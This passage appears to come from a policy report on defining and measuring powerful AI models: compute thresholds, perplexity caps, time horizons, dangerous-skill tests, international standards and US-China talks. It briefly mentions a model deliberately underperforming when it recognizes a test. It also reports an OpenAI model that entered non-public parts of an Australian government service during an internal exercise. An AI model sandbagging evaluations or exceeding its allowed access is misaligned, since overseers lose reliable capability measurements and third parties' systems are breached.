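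Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Nesov doubts that the disclosure is as bad for monitoring as backslashN fears. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, as Nesov supposes, a rival would still need about 10^26 to match it. These guesses suggest that the strongest models may still be near today's American threshold, but another sixfold improvement would reduce what the rival needs to less than 2 × 10^25.

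### Compute that the total leaves out

A company can also make a model more capable without using more training compute, by letting it work for longer on each problem. The model in the earlier example, with 200 billion active parameters, needs about 4 × 10^11 operations to produce a token, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning take about 4 × 10^14 operations. Writing a million tokens takes a thousand times as many operations and may solve a problem that the shorter attempt couldn't.

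A threshold on training compute cannot account for the compute a model uses to produce answers. A government could try to limit the compute used for each answer, but customers can split a problem across many requests and often decide how long the model works.

Distillation leaves a similar gap, because a small model's total doesn't include the operations that trained the large model it learned from.

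### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a number that would account for better algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI methods draw on an intelligence that comes from one fairly simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to compare how well their models predict text.

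Suppose a model reads a passage it has never seen and assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that come next. Its perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss because they measure it after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning.

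Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure. If a company finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a sixth of the operations, the compute figure falls but the perplexity doesn't change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who for this reason calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

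OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster. Other measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers don't agree on why.

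The earlier record is a bigger problem for perplexity as a measure of power. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar loss. Yet users would have noticed an enormous difference between them, most of which came from training after the prediction stage. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

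Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. On the same index, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 and its reasoning model o3 scored 149, although GPT-4.5 was the better predictor. The comparison is imperfect because the tests used different settings. Outsiders can't easily repeat it because the index relies mostly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, according to the reference notes *Epoch AI*.

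The best public estimate of how much progress perplexity misses comes from models anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a line predicting the capability scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress would have continued under a perplexity cap (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent).

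If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would. The estimate comes from a period when nobody had a cap, and a company that couldn't improve its predictor would presumably put more money into everything else. One of Kaplan's objections is, similarly, that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could create its own safety problems.

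Checking the number is hard but possible. OpenAI measured its models on private text from its own codebase, so nobody else can reproduce the figures. Two companies that split text into different tokens will also get different results on the same passage, but Ivanov corrected for this and got much the same answer on web text, computer code and a mixture of other material. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all the companies.

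Kaplan also objects that perplexity is easy to game, and Larsen and colleagues give an absurd example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text, but it could still be brilliant at designing software. An auditor would notice the missing letter, but might not notice an unusual choice of training data that made the model look like a worse predictor than it was. Larsen and colleagues would let auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appeared.

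They support the cap anyway, because they think an incomplete limit is better than none. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that their companies couldn't yet use. If somebody stole those discoveries, or a company abandoned the limit, capabilities could jump. They would therefore also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, which would be much harder to check than a score.

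### Time horizons

METR measures how much work a model can do alone, which is closer to what worries most people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, up from about one hour in March 2025.

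Time horizons reflect gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which compute thresholds and perplexity leave out. Legislators with no training in machine learning can also understand a description like "does three days of an engineer's work unaided."

But the measurement takes more work as models improve. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 tasks of 27 hours each and has three people attempt every task to establish how long it takes. That is 4,050 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person, before anyone has tested a model. By the time the test is ready, models may be too capable for it to measure. METR also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans on its coding and optimization tasks, so comparing models with those humans is a poor way to measure further progress. Tasks without a checkable answer avoid some of these problems but need expert judges,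 who may disagree.

Errors matter more when the measure is changing quickly. If an estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the date a model crossed a legal limit would be uncertain by about 3.6 months either way, which is long enough for a company to release another model.

*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 forum post, objected that METR's short tasks tended to be easy ones such as web searches, while the long ones also demanded specialist knowledge. A model might therefore fail a ten-hour task because it lacked the knowledge, not because the task was long. A model with a modest time horizon on software tasks could also still give advice about a pathogen that is good enough to be dangerous.

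An outside evaluator can run these tests without seeing how the developer trained the model. But the developer could lower the measured horizon by supplying a version with poor tools or a small reasoning budget. A model that recognized it was being tested might also deliberately do badly. The evaluator needs enough access to try better tools and larger budgets.

### Tests for dangerous skills

A regulator who fears biological attacks can test directly whether a model would help someone carry one out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a threat simulation in which novices attempt the core steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The result is the difference between the two groups' success rates. If 4 of 100 novices succeed alone and 19 of 100 succeed with the model, the model raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. The company should decide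 beforehand how large a rise would be intolerable without further safeguards.

This is the most relevant evidence for a law about catastrophic risk, and the hardest to get. The trials take weeks and need volunteers, laboratories and secrecy. They have to use harmless substitutes for the real materials, so success in a trial might not carry over to the real ones. A law would also need separate tests for biology, hacking and escape from human control, since a good result on one shows little about the others.

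Developers could get a reassuring result by recruiting unusually weak novices, giving them too little time with the model, or testing it with its refusals switched on, even though a thief would switch them off. A government laboratory could repeat the test if the company gave the lab the model without safeguards.

Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and such commitments rely on accurate tests. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned that these tests were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Failing a test is good evidence that a model is dangerous, but a model may pass only because the testers didn't try hard enough.

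### Measuring the laboratory instead

Some of the most useful numbers may describe the company rather than its model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well staff oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to what its internal risk teams have.

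Outsiders could not check these figures without such access, because the figures depend heavily on definitions. If an engineer glances at an agent's work once a day, one company might call that supervision and another automation. A company could also make its work look less automated by adding a few human sign-offs.

California may need figures of this kind anyway. In November 2026 its Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes a proposal for baseline standards for all AI companies. Under these standards, a company that stayed under 10^26 would have some duties, but the state would still have to decide which systems needed the closest testing and how much self-improvement to allow.

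### Lists that experts revise

A government could avoid relying on one measure by letting experts decide which models to cover. The EU comes closest, because it has a scientific panel and the Commission can designate models. The Commission can also change the compute threshold as technology improves. Designation could cover a model trained on very little compute, provided the experts hear about it. Companies would lobby the experts and might present an important new model as a minor update. If the Commission publishes its reasons, outsiders can at least challenge them.

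California's experts have less power, because only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first yearly review of those definitions as due by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology stopped taking comments for that review before June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, but it is instructed to assess recent evidence and so should be able to consider the figures.

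The review's preference for simple, verifiable definitions is a reason to use compute. But the department must also make sure that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier, and compute is now a poor way to identify them. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the current thresholds as clear and narrow but accepts that the definition could be improved.

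Annual revision may also be too slow. Between reviews, the compute needed for a given capability would fall sixfold at Ho's rate, and time horizons would grow about tenfold at METR's. Experts who could act within weeks would be more useful, though companies would have less warning of their duties.

### What would count as proof

People who defend compute as a first filter need the threshold to identify every company that can build a powerful model, but not every powerful model. Anthropic's models under 10^26 are therefore consistent with their claim if Anthropic has also trained a larger one. The claim would be refuted if a company that had never trained a model above the threshold produced one at the frontier. Critics who side with Hooker could reasonably ask supporters to name next year's threshold in advance, so that evaluators can later count the dangerous models below it.

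The case for perplexity as a limit depends mainly on how much capability grows while perplexity stays fixed. If evaluators repeated Ivanov's analysis on closed models and found 10 per cent instead of 52, Kaplan's first objection would be much weaker. If they found 90, Pachocki could hardly defend perplexity as a limit, even if it remained useful for research. Larsen and colleagues would accept a less effective limit, because they support a cap that merely slows progress.

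Supporters of time horizons would have to show that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do 27-hour jobs in real companies, with unclear instructions and colleagues who change their minds. The best evidence for dangerous-skill tests would be a record in which independent teams, with more time and better tools, retested each model that passed and found no dangerous ability that the first testers had missed.

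Evaluators could run most of these comparisons on the same models. They would need the training records, a version without refusals and, for perplexity, the base model from before reinforcement learning, which the leading companies rarely let outsiders use.

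## Do national categories overlap enough for common technical standards?

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as testing software or keeping records. If several countries accepted the same standard, a company with a CV-ranking tool could test it once and show all of them the results. But this saves work only if those countries regulate similar systems and require similar information about them.

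### Eight uses under five schemes

The US categories apply only when a federal agency uses the system. In South Korea, a system in a listed field is high-impact only if its effects could also be significant.

| Use | US 2024 (agencies only) | US 2025 (agencies only) | EU AI Act | Canada | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid control | Safety list | Presumed high-impact | High-risk if a safety component | Outside | Listed field |
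| CV screening | Rights list | Presumed, for federal jobs | High-risk | Unclear whether a federal job applicant is a "client" | Listed field |
| Credit scoring | Rights list | Presumed for federal loans | High-risk | Scored if a department uses it to decide on a loan | Listed field |
| Suicide-risk prediction | Both lists | Presumed | Probably high-risk, as a medical device | Scored only if it supports an administrative decision | Listed field if a medical device |
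| Live facial recognition in public | Rights list | Presumed | Banned for police, with exceptions; otherwise high-risk | Scored only if it supports an administrative decision | Listed field for criminal investigations |
| Exam monitoring | Rights list | Not listed | High-risk | Outside, for schools and universities | Unclear for schools |
| Benefit-fraud detection | Rights list | Presumed | High-risk if it helps to reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit | Scored | Listed field, as a public service |
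| General-purpose model with no set use | Neither list | Not listed | Not high-risk, but has separate duties | Outside | Not high-impact, but may have separate duties |

The schemes agree completely only on the last row of the table, where none of them puts a general-purpose model in its use-based category before the model has an intended use.

Benefit-fraud detection comes closest to being covered everywhere, because the user is nearly always a public body. If the user were a public body in every row, the four schemes other than Canada's would all cover six of the seven specific uses (all but exam monitoring), at least in their usual form.

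Most of the differences between national categories come from scope. When a bank scores a mortgage applicant, EU and South Korean law apply but the US memoranda don't, because they cover only federal agencies' use of AI, even though OMB listed credit scoring in 2024. Canada's directive omits grid control because it covers only decisions about clients.

The categories also differ in which uses they list. OMB dropped student cheating from its list, so a US agency could cover it only through the definition's general reference to "access to education". South Korea lists the assessment of schoolchildren, which might not include watching them for cheating and doesn't extend to universities. The EU lists exam monitoring at every level of education. A stadium that scans visitors' faces to identify them is using a high-risk system in the EU, but South Korea's entry on biometrics concerns criminal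 investigations.

Jurisdictions can treat the same system differently because their tests are worded differently. Suppose software flags 500 benefit claims as possible fraud, and an investigator then examines each one from scratch. A US agency could argue that the flag isn't a principal basis for her decision. Canada would cover the software because it supports the decision. In the EU, the software probably profiles the claimants, so its provider couldn't use the exemption for systems that don't materially influence the outcome.

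The national schemes overlap enough to justify common tests for hiring, lending, medical software and public benefits. Whether a scheme covers government agencies or private companies matters least to the people who write standards, because an engineer can use the same method to compare how a CV-ranking tool treats men and women whether a US agency or a French supermarket uses it. Differences between the lists of regulated uses matter more, because companies have little reason to pay for a common standard on a use that only one country regulates.

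### Shared words

Governments have made the most progress on defining AI itself. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, revised its definition in November 2023. It now defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out, from the input it receives, how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. Under this definition, AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

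The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI define an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD. South Korea's definition is also close to the OECD's, as was the one in Colorado's 2024 act. California's SB 53 adapts the OECD's wording to define an AI model.

The US memoranda use a different definition, which Congress wrote into a defence act in 2018. A system can meet it in any of five ways, such as being "designed to think or act like a human". In practice, it covers much the same software as the EU's, because OMB and the AI Act's recitals both exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. Canada's directive can cover such systems, so a program that calculates a pension from a fixed formula could fall under it but wouldn't count as AI under the US or EU definition.

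The EU and the United States also tried to agree on a longer vocabulary. Their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials that began in 2021, published a non-binding list of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and a revised edition in April 2024. The Council met for the sixth time that April and doesn't appear to have met since. OMB's 2025 memorandum kept the definition of AI from the defence act.

What happens to the list probably matters less than it seems, because two governments can define "bias" identically and still disagree about how much bias to allow in a hiring tool.

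### Crosswalks

Another way to connect different schemes is a crosswalk, a table that pairs each part of one document with the nearest part of another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

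NIST's crosswalks are tables that compare its framework with international standards on AI management and risk, Singapore's AI Verify testing programme and Japan's guidelines for business. An early one compared the qualities NIST expects of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness, with the OECD's principles and the EU's proposed AI Act. A company that has followed NIST's framework can use the crosswalks to find which of its existing documents might satisfy a foreign requirement.

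But a crosswalk only pairs topics. It might match a NIST passage about measuring bias with an EU duty to examine training data for bias, but a company could measure bias as NIST describes without meeting the EU duty. Crosswalks also go out of date. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, which could leave less text to match with some foreign provisions on fairness.

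### How standards cross borders

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write standards that companies anywhere can adopt. Two of these standards directly concern the duties in the table.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI. The organization must adopt a policy, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls, audit the results and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify the organization, but the certificate doesn't establish that any particular product is safe or fair.

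ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. US agencies, Canadian departments and some EU deployers have to write impact assessments of some kind, so a vendor could use this guidance to prepare one set of information for all of them.

Trade law gives governments a reason to use such standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim such as safety. A country that wrote its own test for AI in medical devices might therefore have to explain why the international one was unsuitable.

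But this duty has large gaps. The agreement covers goods, so it may not apply to a CV-ranking service that a company provides online. It also exempts governments' specifications for their own purchases, so it does little to bind OMB. US agencies can still adopt international standards, since OMB told chief AI officers in 2024 to encourage the use of voluntary consensus standards where appropriate.

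In Europe, standards have more legal force. Two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, write the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. A standard becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect in several steps:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write it.
2. JTC 21 drafts the text.
3. The national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft at a stage called the enquiry.
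4. After revisions, they normally hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law. If so, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has the reference published in the EU's Official Journal.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. Providers can show compliance in another way, but few will want the extra work and uncertainty.

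JTC 21 can adopt an international standard, adapt one or write its own, as it did for quality management. Adam Leon Smith's blog post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* calls the quality management standard "home-grown" and notes that the committee was taking ISO/IEC 24970 forward as a joint international and European text.

Europe has separate texts partly because the AI Act addresses harm to the public, while many management standards address an organization's own objectives. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard, states that it isn't meant for managing risks to organizations themselves. For example, an unfair ranking that nobody notices could pose little risk to a hiring-software company, but the applicants would still lose their chance of an interview.

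European standards can also spread beyond the EU. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, and under their rules each member adopts European standards as national ones without changes. Britain has no AI Act, but it can end up with British standards written to fit the EU's. Following one gives a British company no presumption of conformity at home, but will make it easier to sell its product in France.

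### The European standards in late 2026

So far, the only AI Act standard to complete all these steps appears to be EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard mainly covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything".

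The standards on what the product must do are further behind. The draft on risk management went to enquiry only in May 2026. A fact sheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, still lists it as under development, along with the first part of a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. It reports 18 published standards and 35 in progress, but the published ones include background reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

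The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and they were originally due by the end of April 2025. After JTC 21 missed that date, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft with a positive enquiry could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would then deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. If a disability group pointed out at the enquiry that a draft ignored applicants who use screen readers, companies could still get a presumption of conformity from the uncorrected text while the group waited for the revision.

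CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. They also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

The delay also led the Commission to propose, in November 2025, that the high-risk duties start only once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with fixed dates as a backstop. The start date would then have depended partly on a private committee's progress. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

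In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union also blamed late guidance and the late appointment of national authorities, without saying how much each contributed. Late standards probably mattered a great deal to companies, because a provider without a standard has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and the regulator may disagree.

The Omnibus will also create more work for standards bodies. It directs the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product laws, so that the maker of an AI medical device, for example, doesn't have to test and document the same thing twice. These combined standards will probably take even longer, because the texts they would combine don't exist yet.

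### Who decides how much discrimination is acceptable?

Optimists about common standards think different laws can share a core of management and testing practices. Every scheme in the table requires someone to identify risks, keep records, test the system and respond to failures, whatever the law calls the system. CEN-CENELEC says standards also "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice".

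Critics accept much of this for physical safety, where engineers can draw on accident data. But like Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, they doubt standards bodies are suited to questions about rights. They think legislators and courts should decide how much worse a hiring tool may treat one group than another.

The quality management standard is good evidence for the optimists. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has clauses on staff competence, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Nearly all of this would be as useful in South Korea or Canada as in the EU. It also has annexes that match its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, so a company that already follows either can reuse some of its work.

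But less of the draft applies across countries than this list of topics suggests, because it explains "quality" as compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. A South Korean company could use the same filing system and incident procedure at home, but it would have to replace the legal requirements that the system exists to meet.

The draft on risk management is a better test of the critics' argument because it covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights together. It treats risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

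So JTC 21 leaves the provider to decide how much discrimination is acceptable, which may worry the critics more than a decision by JTC 21 would. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a ranking tool shortlists 100 of the men and 80 of the women. The women's rate is 8 per cent and the men's is 10, a ratio of 0.8. The tool would pass at a company that had set its minimum ratio at 0.8 and fail at one that had set it at 0.9. Both companies could have followed the procedure in the standard, provided each could justify its figure.

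The law doesn't set the missing threshold either. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths generally counted as evidence of discrimination, so this tool would have narrowly passed. EU equality law has no fixed ratio. A court would consider the circumstances and whether the employer could justify the difference, so it might find a ratio of 0.85 discriminatory in one case and accept 0.75 in another.

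An annex to the draft discusses how protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set criteria for interfering with those rights. But the annex is "informative", meaning it contains guidance but no requirements. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex on consulting people about their rights, which is also informative. A provider could therefore comply with either draft without consulting any job applicants.

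The draft doesn't set tolerances for physical safety either, so the maker of a grid controller would also have to choose its own acceptable failure rate unless another standard or regulation supplied one. The critics' distinction between safety and rights is still useful, because industries such as medical devices have detailed safety standards that can supply these tolerances, and there is no comparable body of standards for discrimination. JTC 21 has been drafting a separate standard on bias, and the critics' objection will apply in full if the final text sets a maximum gap between groups.

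Even for safety, a standard depends on the law behind it. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a worker and never applies the emergency brake. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. Manufacturers can use the Act's standards for now, but Ståhl and Romani write that those standards "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee".

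Who gets to write the standards is also in dispute. Private bodies draft the EU's harmonised standards and normally sell them, even though the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that these standards are part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that the public couldn't see meeting minutes or a list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended the process by citing the World Trade Organization's principles on standards and CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, which both call for transparency.

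The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to act on how these organizations develop AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports, however, that experts from ANEC, a consumer body, contributed to the first standard from the beginning.

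Publishing the minutes would show outsiders who had argued for what, but it wouldn't give a technical committee the authority to decide how much unequal treatment is tolerable. It would be better for the standard to specify the measurements and for each country's law to set the limit. Every provider of a hiring tool would then report shortlisting rates for the same groups, calculated in the same way from a sample of a stated size. Regulators in Brussels and Seoul could reach different verdicts on the tool that shortlisted 100 men and 80 women, but the company would have to test it only once.

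## Will governments agree on a definition of the most powerful systems?

A country that regulates hiring tools strictly can protect its own job applicants even if its neighbours do nothing. It has less control over the most powerful models, because someone could use a model trained in one country to attack a hospital in another. Governments that fear this have good reason to agree on which models they mean, and since 2023 they have issued several joint statements about advanced AI. But none of these gives developers a reliable way to tell whether it applies to a particular model.

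### What the international texts cover

| Text or body | What it covers | Test | Step of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process (October 2023) | "Advanced AI systems" | None | Shared words, plus voluntary duties |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | "Frontier" AI | At least as capable as "today's most advanced models" | Shared words |
| Seoul declaration and ministerial statement (May 2024) | "Frontier AI" | None, but ministers promised to work on thresholds | Shared words |
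| Seoul company commitments (May 2024) | "Frontier AI" | At least as capable as "the most advanced models" | Shared words, plus voluntary duties |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (September 2024) | AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | No list or number | Binding commitments, once in force |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | "Advanced AI" | None | Shared words, with some work towards mutual acceptance of assessments |
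| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | AI in the "non-military domain" | None | Shared words |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | AI in general | None | Shared words |
| US-China dialogue (September 2026) | "SI" in Washington, "AI" in Beijing | None | Not yet at shared words |

The G7 countries wrote a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop "advanced AI systems", which they explained as "the most advanced AI systems". That phrase is no easier to apply, so companies decide for themselves whether the code is meant for them. Since 2025, the OECD has published companies' reports on how they follow it, including reports from OpenAI, Google and the Canadian telecoms company TELUS. The vague wording does no harm while the code is voluntary, but if a law used it, TELUS might not know whether it had to report.

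At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU came closer to a testable definition. They described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and included some narrow systems that could also cause harm. But if "today" means the date of the declaration, any model as good as GPT-4 will always count as frontier AI, even though by late 2026 anyone could download a better one.

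Six months later, sixteen companies left the word "today's" out of the definition in their Seoul commitments. Their threshold for frontier AI therefore rises as the best models improve, which causes the opposite problem. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen may no longer count as frontier AI once developers release much better models, although it is as dangerous as before.

The Seoul companies, which included China's Zhipu, also promised to set their own thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without more safeguards. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said in Seoul that they would work on common thresholds, and suggested considering whether a model could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight. They wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement contained no thresholds,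 and the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it.

The government institutes that test AI may get closer to agreement than the ministers. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The members run the same tests on the same model and compare their results. They learned early on that small differences in method can change a score. If they settled on a common method, a developer might eventually need only one test report for several countries. But China isn't a member, and the network can't make any government accept a result.

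About 90 countries and organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit. The declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI and doesn't single out powerful models. Companies at the summit made separate "frontier AI" commitments to share information about how people use their models and to test them in more languages, neither of which requires a definition of frontier AI.

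The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, so neither could set a limit for military models. The panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe how capable models have become but can't tell governments where to put a threshold. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

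### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so a definition would achieve little unless both governments accepted it. According to an account from Fudan University, the two governments' talks about AI date back to a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva the following May.

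The Trump administration discussed the most powerful AI models with China at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting those models. The Chinese government then announced an AI dialogue as a result of the summit, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had made no similar announcement.

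The US and China got further in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, in talks that excluded chip export controls. By the end of that week, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

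The United States and China announced the same agreement in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout.

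The different uses of "super intelligence" could matter if anyone drafts a treaty. Trump uses the term for AI as a whole because he dislikes the name "artificial intelligence". Sanders and Casar use almost the same word in their bill for systems that at least match human performance across many tasks, and OpenAI's leaders use it for something that nobody has built yet. Depending on the definition, an agreement about "SI" could cover all AI, including spam filters, or only systems that don't exist yet.

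The US and Chinese governments also have not defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of what either side has to report, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

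In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, officials could have argued either way about whether the White House had to call Beijing, and probably would have if the call was embarrassing. The model had entered a foreign government's computers, which sounds serious, but it had apparently done little damage.

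In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out a longer agenda. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. China's public summary of the September agreement didn't mention either subject.

Nine days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He also said AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In July, he had called for shared rules and technical standards.

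Reports differ on whether the two presidents agreed on anything new in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they did, and that they discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. But according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The ministry would have had strong reason to publicize one, so the reported agreement on guardrails is doubtful.

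American policy towards wider international rules has been more consistent. At the New Delhi summit, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI". Along with the refusal to sign in Paris and the vote against the UN panel, this suggests that the administration will talk to China about specific dangers but won't let an international body write rules for American companies. The two governments might still agree on a definition, but only a narrow one that they control.

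### Few companies and shared dangers

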